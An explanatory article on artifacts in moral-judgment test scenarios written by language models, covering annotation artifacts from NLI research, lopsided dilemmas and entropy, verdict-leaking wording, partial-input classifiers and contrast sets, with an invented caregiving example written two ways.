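# Artifacts in moral scenarios written by language models

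## How models come to write moral test cases, and what counts as an artifact

A language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and people ask them moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague or whether a friend deserves another chance. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, cites research suggesting that a chatbot's advice can influence what its users decide. Researchers therefore want to know what moral judgments the models give, and they usually test this in a format borrowed from psychology. They show the model a short text describing a situation (a scenario, or vignette) and ask for a verdict, such as "wrong", "permissible" or "choose option A". An item consists of a scenario, its question, its answer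 options and, where there is one, its reference answer.

A serious test needs hundreds or thousands of items, and since about 2022 researchers have increasingly asked a language model to write them. The generator is the model that writes the scenarios, and the evaluated model is the one whose verdicts the researchers score. Generated scenarios cost little to produce and are grammatical and on topic, but they tend to resemble one another in ways that real situations do not. The wording may hint at the answer, one option may be plainly better, every event in the story may bear on the choice, and the same plots may recur. Researchers call such features artifacts when they come from the way the items were made and can change the scores.

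### Four sources of scenarios

Clausen and colleagues sorted the material in 45 datasets by whether it came from the web, scholars, lay people, or language models. They treated scenarios separately from their labels, the judgments attached to them, because the two often come from different sources.

Web forums give researchers real problems in people's own words, in bulk and for almost nothing. The best-known source is a section of Reddit where users describe something they did and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The dataset Scruples takes its scenarios from these posts and its labels from the strangers' votes. In one post, a smoker admits to walking down a flight of stairs to avoid a man in a wheelchair who was asking people for cigarettes. The post also mentions the local tobacco tax, the writer's headphones and the number of steps. Voters sided with the writer seven to four.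 Anonymity may make people franker, but it also makes abuse easier, and the users are disproportionately young men in North America.

Test material written by scholars offers control, because psychologists have spent decades building questionnaires and vignettes on explicit theories and trying them out on people. However, there are few such texts, and they are suited to human subjects. Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024) add in *Right vs. Right* that people who write surveys for humans cut overlapping questions, whereas overlap is useful for testing whether a language model gives the same answer when a question is reworded.

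Lay writers, usually crowd workers paid per task on a website, can write large amounts of text to order. In their survey, Clausen and colleagues criticize the tasks researchers have given them. For much of ETHICS, a widely used dataset, crowd workers had to turn philosophical theories such as utilitarianism into test items, and Clausen and colleagues judge many of the results to be matters of etiquette, preference or common sense. One item is about whether it is wrong to bring a passport when boarding a plane.

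Language models are fast, follow detailed instructions, and can produce scenarios without anyone's private troubles going into the dataset, though they may reproduce private text from their training data. According to the survey's listings, a model wrote, altered or labelled some of the material in 24 of the 45 datasets. Some teams give the model no examples in the prompt, as for the clear-cut scenarios in MoralChoice. Others supply examples or, as in OffTheRails, a causal template to fill in. Clausen and colleagues warn that generated text can contain patterns that natural text lacks, and that it is circular to evaluate language models with the output of language models.

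The survey lists 27 of the 45 datasets as derived from one another, and most of those trace back to ETHICS, Scruples or Social-Chem-101. A generator that takes its examples from one of these datasets inherits that dataset's oddities.

### A simple recipe

*Right vs. Right* is a simple example of generation. Yuan and colleagues wanted dilemmas in which two good things conflict, and they took four conflicts from a 1996 book by Rushworth Kidder: truth against loyalty, individual against community, short term against long term, and justice against mercy. They first had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, propose scenarios only to collect areas of life in which dilemmas arise. This gave 23 areas, from healthcare to sports. A second prompt named one area and one conflict and asked for five scenarios in a fixed template. The template had slots for the scenario, an explanation of how it shows the conflict,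 an action that follows the first value, an action that follows the second, and a good and a bad consequence of each action.

The team sent the same prompts to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Each of the two generators wrote ten scenarios for every combination of area and conflict, for a total of 1,840. The team kept the 1,730 whose replies followed the format exactly and whose explanations mentioned both values. The scenarios needed no separate labelling because the template had already tied each action to a value, so the researchers could read an evaluated model's preferences directly from its choices.

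Neither filter checked the scenario itself. The prompt emphatically forbade the generator to use words relating to the two values or to explain the dilemma. Yet the paper's sample scenario for short term against long term has a software developer choosing between cutting corners "in the short term" and ensuring quality "in the long term". Its sample for truth against loyalty has a woman torn between telling her sister-in-law "the truth" and protecting her brother. No later step checked whether the generator had followed the prompt.

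Other methods use people to label what the models write. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) gave two versions of GPT-4o four existing dilemmas as examples and had them write similar scenarios, along with actions, consequences, and arguments for and against each action. Judges from a pool of eight people with at least graduate training then rated the arguments. Their agreement was 0.68 on one task and 0.70 on the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Human rating is a much stronger check than a format filter, but the judges did not rate whether the scenarios resembled situations people face.

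All these generators are chat models, so they have gone through safety tuning. This stage of training follows the initial text-prediction stage and teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and prefer harmless answers. Most of the evaluated models have gone through it too. The same kind of training may therefore shape both the situations in the test and the verdicts on them, which is a specific way the test could be circular.

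### One case, written twice

An invented example will make the differences easier to discuss. Two adult children have to divide the care of their mother. Here is the case as someone on a forum might post it:

> **Am I wrong for asking my brother to pay me for looking after Mum?**
>
> Sorry, this is long. Mum is 81 and had a fall in November. It wasn't a bad one, but she won't do the stairs now, so I go round most days, because I'm twelve minutes away and Paul is in Leeds. I do her shopping, tablets and bins. He rings her Sundays and to be fair he paid for the boiler (£2,300) and set up the pharmacy thing online that none of us can log into. I dropped to four days at work in January. Nobody asked me to, he says, which is true. I also lived at Mum's rent free for three years after my divorce and he's brought that up twice. Our sister Jen doesn't come into it, don't ask. Anyway at Easter I said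 if he can't do weekends he should cover the day's pay I've lost. He went quiet, and then his wife messaged to say I was putting a price on Mum. Mum says she doesn't want anyone fussing and can somebody take the cat to the vet. I'm not even sure I want the money. Am I being unreasonable?

And here it is as a generator might write it, at about the length and in the manner of the samples from Yuan and colleagues:

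> Maria, a dedicated nurse, has selflessly cared for her elderly mother, Eleanor, for the past two years. Her brother David, a successful businessman, rarely visits or offers help. Exhausted and struggling to balance work and her own family, Maria must decide whether to ask David to share the responsibility or continue carrying the burden alone to keep the peace.
>
> Action A: Maria has an honest conversation with David and asks him to share their mother's care fairly.
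>
> Action B: Maria continues to care for her mother alone and hides her exhaustion from her family.

The two texts have little in common beyond their subject. A reader of the forum version has to work out what the quarrel is about (the money, the boiler, the three years' rent, Jen) and may well want to ask something before answering. In the model version, the issues are already sorted out for the reader, and the word "selflessly" appears before the question.

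### The 2018 finding

The idea of an artifact became established in language model research through a different kind of test, natural language inference. A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true, might be true, or must be false given the premise. To build a large collection of such pairs, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and had them write one hypothesis of each kind. Nobody should be able to tell which kind a hypothesis is without seeing the caption.

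In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It identified the correct relation for 67 percent of SNLI, where always giving the most common answer would score about 34 percent. On MultiNLI, a more varied collection, its accuracy was 52 to 54 percent against a baseline of 35. The classifier could do this because of the workers' writing habits. To write something false, they tended to use "nobody" or "no", or say that everyone was asleep. To write something certainly true, they made the caption vaguer, for example by changing a dog to an animal. To write something merely possible, they added a purpose or an adjective. Some of these habits came from the instructions, whose worked example changed two dogs in a field to "animals outdoors".

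Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data for Recognizing Textual Entailment*, also predicted SNLI's labels without the captions. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check on ten datasets and, on six, did better than always guessing the most common answer. The largest relative gains came on the two datasets where people had written hypotheses to fit a given label. One dataset that software had converted from other material was also badly affected, so the habits of human writers are not the only cause.

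In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all models from 2023, almost the same instructions as the crowd workers. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis reached between 86 and 96 percent accuracy on the three model-written sets, against 72 percent on the human one. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurred more than 10,000 times in the roughly 134,000 training pairs in the GPT-4 set, mostly to contradict a caption about something else. A classifier trained on the crowd's sentences did better on GPT-4's (88 percent) than on the crowd's own, which suggests that GPT-4's sentences had many of the same patterns in a stronger form.

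This comparison comes close to isolating machine authorship, since the instructions barely differed. However, it compares many workers with one model answering the same prompt repeatedly, without any filtering, and the sentences have nothing to do with morality. The method is also hard to apply to moral scenarios. The hypothesis-only test works because the hypothesis cannot settle the question by itself. A moral scenario has no natural division of this kind, because "selflessly" is in the same sentence as the two years of care, which are a legitimate reason for a verdict.

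### What counts as an artifact

An artifact is a regular feature of the items that comes from how they were made and can affect scores without reflecting the ability being tested. A single clumsy scenario is not an artifact, but a dataset in which half the careless siblings are successful businessmen may have one. Patterns that come from the world rather than from how the items were made are not artifacts either. Most quarrels about care involve money and distance, so items that reflect this are accurate.

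An artifact is different from a wrong label. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 of GPT-4's pairs by hand and agreed with 94.3 percent of the labels, slightly more than for the human-written pairs, yet the artifacts were severe. Gururangan and colleagues point out that artifacts do not make any single example incorrect, and that the fault lies in the distribution. An editor can correct wrong labels one item at a time, but deleting every contradiction that contains "no" replaces one artifact with another, because the word then appears only with the other two answers.

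Simplification is harder to separate from artifacts, because whether an omission counts as one depends on the claim being made. Psychologists simplify vignettes so that they can change one thing and see the effect. The Maria and David scenario may be enough to test whether a model leans towards fairness or family peace when it has nothing else to go on. But if the claim is that the model gives families sound advice, the missing boiler and the missing rent are artifacts. Yuan and colleagues concede that real situations are "far more complex and nuanced" than theirs.

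Answer-format effects come from how the researcher asks the question, regardless of who wrote the scenario. Yuan and colleagues asked about each dilemma in four ways, leaving the scenario unchanged but swapping the order of the actions and replacing "which action?" with a yes-or-no comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same action in 96.1 percent of cases when only the order changed, but in 82.7 percent across all four versions of the question. GPT-3.5 did so in 94.8 and 68.7 percent. Researchers can detect these effects by asking the question in another form, but that does not reveal artifacts in the scenario. Wording that the generator writes into the options, such as "honest conversation" in Action A, does count as an artifact.

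### How an artifact misleads

The simplest damage artifacts do is to raise every system's score. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into the items their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong, then ran three leading systems on both parts. The best system scored 86.5 percent overall, with 93.4 percent on the items the classifier got right and 72.7 percent on the rest. If inflated scores were the only problem, one could still trust the ranking of the systems.

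Artifacts can help some systems more than others. On the MultiNLI test set whose texts matched the training material, the best and worst of the three systems were 5 points apart. The gap was 2.3 points on the guessable items and 8.3 on the rest. The ranking stayed the same, but the guessable items had hidden much of the difference between the systems. Machine-written moral tests carry another risk, since a model may do better on text it wrote itself. Yuan and colleagues used two generators partly to guard against this, but both were also among the 20 models they evaluated, so any advantage is shared between two models rather than removed.

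An artifact can also change which ability the test measures, so that even a correct ranking is a ranking on the wrong ability. Someone answering the forum post must first find the facts that matter, an ability called moral sensitivity. Someone answering about Maria only has to weigh the facts already given. According to MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by a research group, Kilov and colleagues (2025) found that language models generally outdid people without ethics training on standard published vignettes, with GPT-4o ahead on four of five measures. But several models did significantly worse than people on new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. The standard vignettes were not chosen for being machine-written, so the result bears on tidy vignettes in general.

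## Dilemmas in which one option is plainly right

Maria's case has the shape of a dilemma, with two actions and something to be said for each, but most readers would probably tell her to talk to David. How hard an item is depends on how people divide over it, and the way to find out is to ask enough of them and count. Ambiguity in this sense is a measurement. Researchers often express it as entropy, a quantity from information theory. With two options, entropy is zero when every judge gives the same verdict and one bit when the votes split evenly. If a share p of the judges chooses the first option, the entropy is

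H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Suppose 30 people judge Maria's case and 29 tell her to talk to David. Then p is 29/30, the first term is about 0.05 and the second about 0.16, so H is 0.21 bits. If the item instead asks whether she should bill David for her lost wages, and people split 16 to 14, both terms are close to 0.5 and H is 0.997 bits.

The split in the votes also limits how well anyone can predict a single judge's verdict. The best strategy is to predict the majority's verdict every time, which matches a randomly chosen judge with probability equal to the majority's share of the votes.

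| Votes among 30 judges | Entropy (bits) | Best possible agreement with one judge | Chance that two judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 29–1 | 0.21 | 97% | 93% |
| 24–6 | 0.72 | 80% | 67% |
| 20–10 | 0.92 | 67% | 54% |
| 16–14 | 1.00 | 53% | 49% |

If a test consisted entirely of items on which annotators split 16–14, and took each reference answer from one annotator, a model with perfect knowledge of public opinion would score about 53 percent, barely better than chance. Using the majority verdict as the reference answer is only a partial fix, because if 16 to 14 reflects the true shares, a second panel of 30 would reverse the majority nearly three times in ten. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether a model can stand in for human annotators, has a related problem. A model that answered at random passed only when the humans' agreement score fell below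 0.1, so the paper recommends the test only where agreement is at least 0.2.

Small panels don't reliably show whether an item is ambiguous. Three judges will all agree one time in four on an item that divides the public evenly, and about half the time on an item that splits the public 80 to 20. Most of the datasets in this section used two to five people per item.

Researchers already use votes to find hard cases in material that people wrote. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) collects questions without consensus by picking those whose human votes have high entropy, including some from *Scruples* (2020), a dataset built on Reddit posts. Human material can be lopsided too. For its two-action choices, *Scruples* paired real actions at random and asked at least five crowd workers which was less ethical. In one pair, all five workers judged the other action less ethical than putting parsley on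 a roommate's scrambled eggs.

### Lopsided, easy and strict

A lopsided dilemma is an item presented as a hard choice on which nearly all judges choose the same option. Thirty out of thirty people will say that a driver should stop for a pedestrian, but that item is still useful for checking that a model knows the obvious. It becomes a problem only if someone offers it as evidence of how a model handles hard choices.

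Philosophers often use "dilemma" more strictly, for a conflict in which a person cannot meet both of two obligations and neither overrides the other. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead use a working definition of a dilemma as a clear conflict between two morally salient options, which need not be the only ones available. When they added compromises, people often chose those. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, prompted their generators for conflicts of the strict kind.

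A vote cannot show that a dilemma is strict. Someone who has made the same promise to two friends and can keep only one may face a strict dilemma, yet 29 of 30 judges might favour the friend the story mentions first. People can also split 16 to 14 over eating meat while each finds the answer obvious, so disagreement within a panel is different from hesitation within a person. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) studied both in choices between two patients. People often hesitated, but the models almost never did, even when the options included flipping a coin. A model's confidence is therefore weak evidence that a case is clear.

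### MoralChoice

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) built MoralChoice, a set of 1,367 scenarios with two possible actions each, and generated the clear cases and hard cases separately. (The paper also gives the total as 1,767, which is a mistake.) They based the scenarios on ten rules of common morality from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", "do not deceive" and "do your duty".

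They generated the low-ambiguity half with GPT-4, without giving it examples. The prompt named a rule, asked for 25 scenarios at a time, each with one action that followed the rule and one that broke it, and included the instruction "No ambiguity". This produced 1,142 scenarios. The team removed duplicates and incoherent scenarios, had three paid annotators judge whether one action was clearly preferable, and kept 687. All three annotators gave the same answer about 90 percent of the time. In one of the remaining scenarios, a surgeon chooses between following procedure to save the patient and making a critical mistake.

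The ambiguous scenarios took more work. Without examples to follow, the models then available, including OpenAI's text-davinci-003, wrote scenarios of limited quality and diversity. The team does not report that these scenarios were one-sided, so this is not direct evidence that they were. The team wrote 100 ambiguous scenarios by hand, ten per rule, and checked among themselves that these were ambiguous. They then showed text-davinci-003 five of the hand-written scenarios at a time and asked for another, with a detail that made breaking the rule more attractive. Of the 2,000 results, 680 passed manual review.

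For the high-ambiguity half of MoralChoice, annotators were asked only which rules each action broke, not which action they preferred, so the "high ambiguity" label rests on the researchers' own judgment and the design of the prompt. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), which uses the dataset, casts doubt on this label by describing the items as choices between two unfavourable actions, one of which is closer to common sense. Yuan and colleagues went further and listed MoralChoice among the works that test right against wrong. Kidder, whose four conflicts they borrowed, calls this category moral temptation. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) still uses both halves of the dataset to measure how often two models make the same choice.

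Scherrer and colleagues gave the scenarios to 28 models. They asked about each scenario in six forms, varying the wording and the order of the actions, and sampled five answers per form for the clear scenarios and ten for the hard ones. They then calculated the entropy of each model's answers with the formula above, using repeated answers from one model in place of votes from many people.

On the clear items, most models reliably chose the sensible action. The exceptions were mainly the smallest models, some of which changed their answers when the question was worded differently. At least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred the worse action on some items, many of which were about games and sport, such as faking a foul in basketball or taking a shortcut in a marathon.

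On the hard items, most models were close to undecided, but seven had an average entropy of about 0.7, which corresponds to an 80–20 split. These included GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two Claude models and text-davinci-003, which had written the expanded set. The choices of GPT-4, the two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also correlated at 0.75 or higher with one another, but none of the four correlated above 0.28 with any model in the cluster containing the open-source models. All four, for example, refused to help a terminally ill mother die.

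The indecision of most models about the hard half does not show that its items are hard. The small models were undecided about the clear items too, so indecision can mean that a model did not understand the question. Besides ambiguity, the two halves differ in their generators, their prompts and their length, with the average situation running to 15 words in the clear half and 36 in the hard half. Human votes on the 680 hard items would have settled how ambiguous they are.

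### How people divide on generated dilemmas

Few researchers have collected such votes. The closest measurement comes from Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), who used everyday dilemmas to study demographic bias in *Moral Safety in LLMs*. They took the dilemmas from DailyDilemmas, a set written by GPT-4, used GPT-4 and human review to rewrite them in the third person with neutral role words, and kept 100. Three annotators independently chose an action for each, once from the dilemma alone and once after reading the consequences of both options.

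Pairs of annotators chose the same action 65 to 69 percent of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was between 0.32 and 0.36. That is roughly the agreement expected if every item split 24–6. If every item had split 29–1, agreement would have been about 93 percent. The annotators read the stories carefully and understood them alike, since their kappa was 0.92 when they marked which option was better for the person described.

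This is evidence against the claim that generated dilemmas are lopsided in general, but a large minority of them could still be. The average would also be 67 percent if a third of the items were unanimous and people split evenly on the rest, and three votes per item are too few to tell whether that happened. The study also has no human-written dilemmas for comparison, so it cannot show whether GPT-4 writes more one-sided dilemmas than people do.

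DailyDilemmas may also be a favourable case because GPT-4 started from contested material. For *DailyDilemmas* (2024), the researchers gave it actions from Social-Chem-101, a dataset of everyday social norms, and chose actions on which they expected the community to be evenly divided or to agree only 75 to 90 percent of the time. Disagreement over the original action does not guarantee disagreement over the story GPT-4 built on it, but the result from Shafiei and colleagues suggests that much of the disagreement remains.

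Other teams check quality in ways that cannot detect lopsidedness, so a dilemma that splits 29 to 1 can still pass. For *D2VBench* (2026), two annotators judged whether the conflict of values in each generated dilemma was clear and close to daily life. For *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025), GPT-4o graded generated scenarios on 20 questions about whether they followed the generation rules, and the best 1,079 went into the dataset. The author graded a tenth of the dilemmas by hand and agreed with GPT-4o in over 92 percent of cases.

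Some newer pipelines do ask about balance, but they ask models. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), model judges check whether both sides of a generated scenario are comparably defensible, and GPT-5 is both one of the writers and one of the judges. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 examined 200 everyday dilemmas from the MoReBench dataset and found a two-sided tension in at least 195. That is a low bar, since Maria's case would pass it: fairness is on one side and family peace on the other. (Filters that keep items on which several model judges disagree are a separate method.)

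Agreement among models is a poor guide to agreement among people. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) put ten value conflicts to 1,649 adults in the United States and to 23 leading models. In one, a user who has had a bad day at work, has little saved and has no other job lined up asks for a resignation letter effective immediately. The majorities among people ranged from 52 to 74 percent. Where the models agreed, their majorities were 87 to 99 percent, and on three of the ten conflicts they went against the human majority. The study did not test machine authorship, but the result matters for anyone who filters generated items with model judges, because a panel of leading models could discard an item as one-sided when people are close to evenly divided on it.

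### Why a generator might favour one option

Safety tuning is one possible explanation for lopsided dilemmas. If this training rewards replies with a clear and wholesome moral, a tuned model asked for a dilemma may write a story with a lesson. The closest evidence comes from models judging dilemmas rather than writing them. Scherrer and colleagues noticed that the most decided models in their survey had gone through safety procedures such as training on human preferences, while open models tuned only on academic tasks stayed undecided. They hypothesized that the procedures gave the models preferences that carried over to ambiguous cases. Google's Flan-T5-XL is a counterexample in their data, since it was tuned only on academic tasks but was among the seven decided models. The decided models were also mostly the largest in their families, so size could explain part of the pattern.

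None of these results tests whether the way models judge dilemmas carries over to the way they write them. In the figures from Yuan and colleagues, when the better-performing models gave the same answer to all four forms of a question, they chose truth over loyalty 93 percent of the time and the long term over the short term 84 percent of the time. The generators may have written dilemmas in which honesty was plainly the better course, or the dilemmas may have been fair and tuned models simply put honesty first. Counting only the dilemmas that a model answered consistently also favours those on which it has a clear preference.

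A simpler explanation is that generators follow the prompt. MoralChoice has clear items because its prompt required them. The prompt in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) instead calls for several plausible options and includes the instruction to "avoid an obviously correct answer". Length may also matter, since a scenario of two or three sentences has room for about one consideration per side, and the weightier one decides the answer. Tuning also doesn't always produce clarity. Even with "No ambiguity" in the prompt, GPT-4 wrote some MoralChoice items that the annotators rejected as ambiguous.

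Giving the same prompt to a base model, which has only been trained to predict text, and to its tuned version, then having people vote on both sets of dilemmas, would separate these explanations. A search found no such comparison.

Another possible cause is preference training, in which a model learns to produce the kind of reply that people or another model prefer when comparing pairs. Safety tuning uses this method among others, but the concern here is that it may reduce variety. If it concentrates a model on its most typical replies, and the model's most typical dilemma has an obvious answer, then most of its dilemmas will too.

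There is better evidence that training makes a model's writing less varied than that it leads the model to write dilemmas with an obvious answer. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares small models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out requests. It uses story prompts from a Reddit writing forum and proposes a way to restore some of the diversity that tuning removes. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that two small models wrote more varied stories when preference training also rewarded novelty. Neither study involves moral dilemmas, and a model with little variety could just as well write the same evenly balanced dilemma every time. Asking one model the same question repeatedly also produces repetition, however the model was trained.

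Templates are a third possible cause. Yuan and colleagues required a good and a bad consequence for every action, and a generator that has to name a bad consequence of an honest conversation may produce a weak one. When they attached a bad consequence to the action a model had chosen and a good one to the alternative, GPT-4o changed its choice in only 5.6 percent of cases, and four other strong models did so in 9 to 10 percent. Yuan and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models lean towards principles over outcomes. Weak consequences or an already lopsided scenario would also produce such low rates.

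However, the 93 percent preference for truth cannot come from the models reading those consequences, because the questions behind that figure did not include them. The template also asked for the consequences last, after the scenario and both actions. The generator saw the whole request in advance, so the request for consequences could still have influenced the scenario, but asking for something good and something bad on each side would, if anything, push towards balance.

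A more likely source of trouble seems to be that the templates for both halves of MoralChoice required the generator to write one action that kept a moral rule and one that broke it. Unless the story gives a strong reason to break the rule, readers are likely to favor keeping it. Scherrer and colleagues evidently saw this, because they asked for such a reason in their prompt for the hard items. Only votes on the 680 items could show whether the generator's reasons were strong enough to divide people.

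## Wording that gives the answer away

Votes on a dilemma measure how much people disagree about it, but they are a poor guide to how it is worded. In one DailyDilemmas story, a couple short of money learn they are expecting a baby. He wants an abortion, but she wants to keep the child. People disagree deeply about such cases. Yet the closing question, as Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) reprint it in *Discerning What Matters*, is whether she should "succumb to the financial pressures" or "stand her ground". Even someone who hadn't read the story could guess which answer the wording favours.

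Verdict leakage is wording that lets a reader infer the reference answer without weighing the facts. Where an item has no reference answer, the same kind of wording pushes the evaluated model towards one option. Leakage is separate from lopsidedness, because a writer can load the wording of a hard case and tell an easy one flatly:

| | Neutral wording | Wording that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| People divide | Maria has given up a day's paid work each week to look after her mother. Should she ask David to make up the lost wages? | Should Maria put a price on her own mother by sending David a bill? |
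| Nearly all agree | A man is on the crossing. The driver can brake or drive on. | A reckless driver bears down on a helpless pensioner. Should he do the decent thing and brake? |

Leakage does little harm on the easy item, which every evaluated model would probably get right anyway. On the hard item, it can make a model look decisive about the conflict when it only followed the wording. It can also bias the human votes. If 28 of 30 people object to "putting a price" on a mother, the dilemma may be lopsided or the phrase may have swayed them. Finding out which would require votes on both wordings.

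### Five editorial moves

Kilov and colleagues use the term pre-highlighting for editing a situation so that the morally relevant facts already stand out. They list five ways vignette writers do this, all of which appear in Maria's story.

1. The writer keeps only details whose moral weight is unmistakable. The boiler that the brother paid for and the three years of free rent both complicate the forum post, and neither is in Maria's story.
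2. The writer chooses words that carry a judgment. Kilov and colleagues give "steal", "lie" and "save" as examples. Maria cares "selflessly" and carries a "burden", Action A is "honest" and "fair", and in Action B she "hides" something.
3. The writer frames the story as an explicit dilemma, usually with a forced choice at the end. The woman on the forum asks whether she was unreasonable in something she has already said, and she isn't sure she wants the money. Maria "must decide" between two actions.
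4. The writer removes things that might catch the eye but don't matter, such as the cat that needs a vet.
5. The writer relies on an expectation that the philosopher Paul Grice described, that people mention only what is relevant. The story never explains why David's job matters, but readers will conclude that a "successful businessman" could afford to help. On the forum, "twelve minutes away" might be a reason, an excuse or just a detail.

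A scenario leaks its answer when it shows the reader which answer the facts support. Pre-highlighting only shows which facts matter, so a story can highlight both sides equally and leak nothing. In Maria's case, most of the leakage comes from the loaded words and some from the businessman. Kilov and colleagues removed loaded words from the scenarios for their second experiment, but they also added irrelevant detail and used unpublished cases, so the models' weaker results there can't be attributed to wording alone.

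### Classifiers that see part of the item

The hypothesis-only test on SNLI hid half of each item. A researcher could run a similar test on moral scenarios by hiding everything except the evaluative words. For Maria's item, a classifier would receive "dedicated", "selflessly", "burden", "honest", "fairly" and "hides", along with each word's position. After training on thousands of such lists and their reference answers, it would predict the answers for new lists. If each option is right half the time, accuracy well above 50 percent would mean that the answer can often be predicted from these words and their positions alone.

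For *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers write 12,000 stories of seven sentences each. The sentences give a norm, a situation, a character's intention, a moral action and its consequence, and an immoral action and its consequence. To prevent artifacts, the researchers instructed workers to avoid morally charged words such as "praised", "assaulted" or "steal" when writing the actions.

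Emelin and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that researchers often adapt to classify text, to classify actions as moral or immoral. Given only the action, it was 84 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They also built a test set from stories whose actions contained none of the 100 words most strongly tied to moral or immoral actions. Accuracy fell only to 79 percent, so the most obvious give-away words seem to explain a small part of the result.

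The rest need not be an artifact, because ordinary knowledge can be enough to answer correctly from part of a moral item. In one story, James either keeps his border collie on her leash or lets her run free. Most people would call letting her run free worse without reading the norm, because they know the risks of a loose dog on a pavement.

The consequences gave away much more. Given only an action and its consequence, the classifier scored 98 to 99 percent. Workers tended to give moral actions happy endings and immoral ones unhappy endings, so the classifier could rely on whether the ending was happy. Emelin and colleagues note that this pattern may be mostly true to life. Even so, *Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements* (2024) uses the stories without their norms and consequences, on the grounds that these contain the reason for the label. The template that Yuan and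 colleagues gave their generators avoids this problem by giving every action one good and one bad consequence.

A dataset can still contain artifacts even if a classifier given only part of each item scores poorly on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) reports that 15 percent of the SNLI items that hypothesis-only classifiers had gotten wrong became solvable once the classifier was also given a single word of the premise. In moral scenarios, a generator might always make the character it names first the sympathetic one, and a classifier given only the adjectives would miss that pattern.

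### Counting words

A simpler test takes one word at a time and asks whether it turns up with one answer more often than chance allows. Let n be the number of items containing the word, p̂ the share of those with a given label, and p₀ the share of all items with that label. Then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Suppose "lied" occurs in 100 items, 80 of them labelled wrong, in a dataset where half of all items are labelled wrong. The share labelled wrong is 0.30 higher among items with the word than in the whole dataset, and the standard error is √(0.25/100), or 0.05, so z is 6. If the word occurred in only 10 items, 8 of them labelled wrong, z would be 1.9, which could easily be due to chance.

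In a dataset with thousands of words, some will seem to give away the answer by chance. *CKBP v2* (2023), a test of everyday common sense, corrects for this by dividing its 1 percent significance level by the 3,852 words it checks, which gives a z threshold of about 4.7. It also ignores words that occur fewer than 20 times. It found 83 words above the threshold but considered none of them frequent enough to be a problem.

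*Competency Problems* (2021), which applied the statistic to SNLI, stresses that a word's frequency matters as well as the rate at which it appears with one label. In Proebsting and Poliak's word counts, "Nobody" occurred 592 times in the crowd's SNLI sentences, 93 percent of them in contradictions, and "swimming" occurred 16,281 times in GPT-4's version, 92 percent of them in contradictions. The formula gives a z of about 31 for the first word and 159 for the second, although the rates are almost the same. The second figure needs some caution because the test treats every occurrence as independent, and occurrences are not independent when a generator repeats one stock phrase thousands of times.

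The statistic assumes that no single word should predict the label. That is reasonable for SNLI but false for moral items, since lying is usually wrong and we would expect "lied" to predict the label. A high z is therefore only a reason to examine a word. If the word is "businessman", the dataset almost certainly has an artifact. "Selflessly" clearly leaks the label, while "lied" could either leak it or fairly describe what happened.

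### Changing a few words so that the answer reverses

A contrast set consists of existing items edited slightly, usually so that the right answer changes. In Maria's story, one could replace "rarely visits or offers help" with "visits daily and pays for a nurse". Asking David to do his fair share would no longer be the obvious choice, although the words "selflessly", "exhausted" and "honest" would remain. A model that relies on those words would still choose Action A.

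*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) describes how the ETHICS test data includes contrast sets where possible, and how automatic filtering was used to reduce misleading cues. The justice items come in groups of four near-identical variants, some with reasonable claims and some with unreasonable ones. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) defines two measures for such groups. Contrast collapse means that the gap between a model's ratings of the reasonable and unreasonable variants shrinks, and contrast flip means that the model rates the unreasonable variants higher. The study uses these measures to test the effect of adding emotion to the prompt, but they would work equally well for loaded wording.

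Fitzgerald (2024), a student, describes contrast sets for Moral Stories in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*. He edited stories from the first 333 rows of the dataset in several ways and tested a RoBERTa classifier like the one Emelin and colleagues had trained. The classifier scored 99.55 percent on 2,000 unedited items (99.8 in the abstract) and 51.6 percent on 188 items where he had changed a few words of the facts and reversed the label. One edit changed the cigarettes that a child gives her classmates to candy cigarettes.

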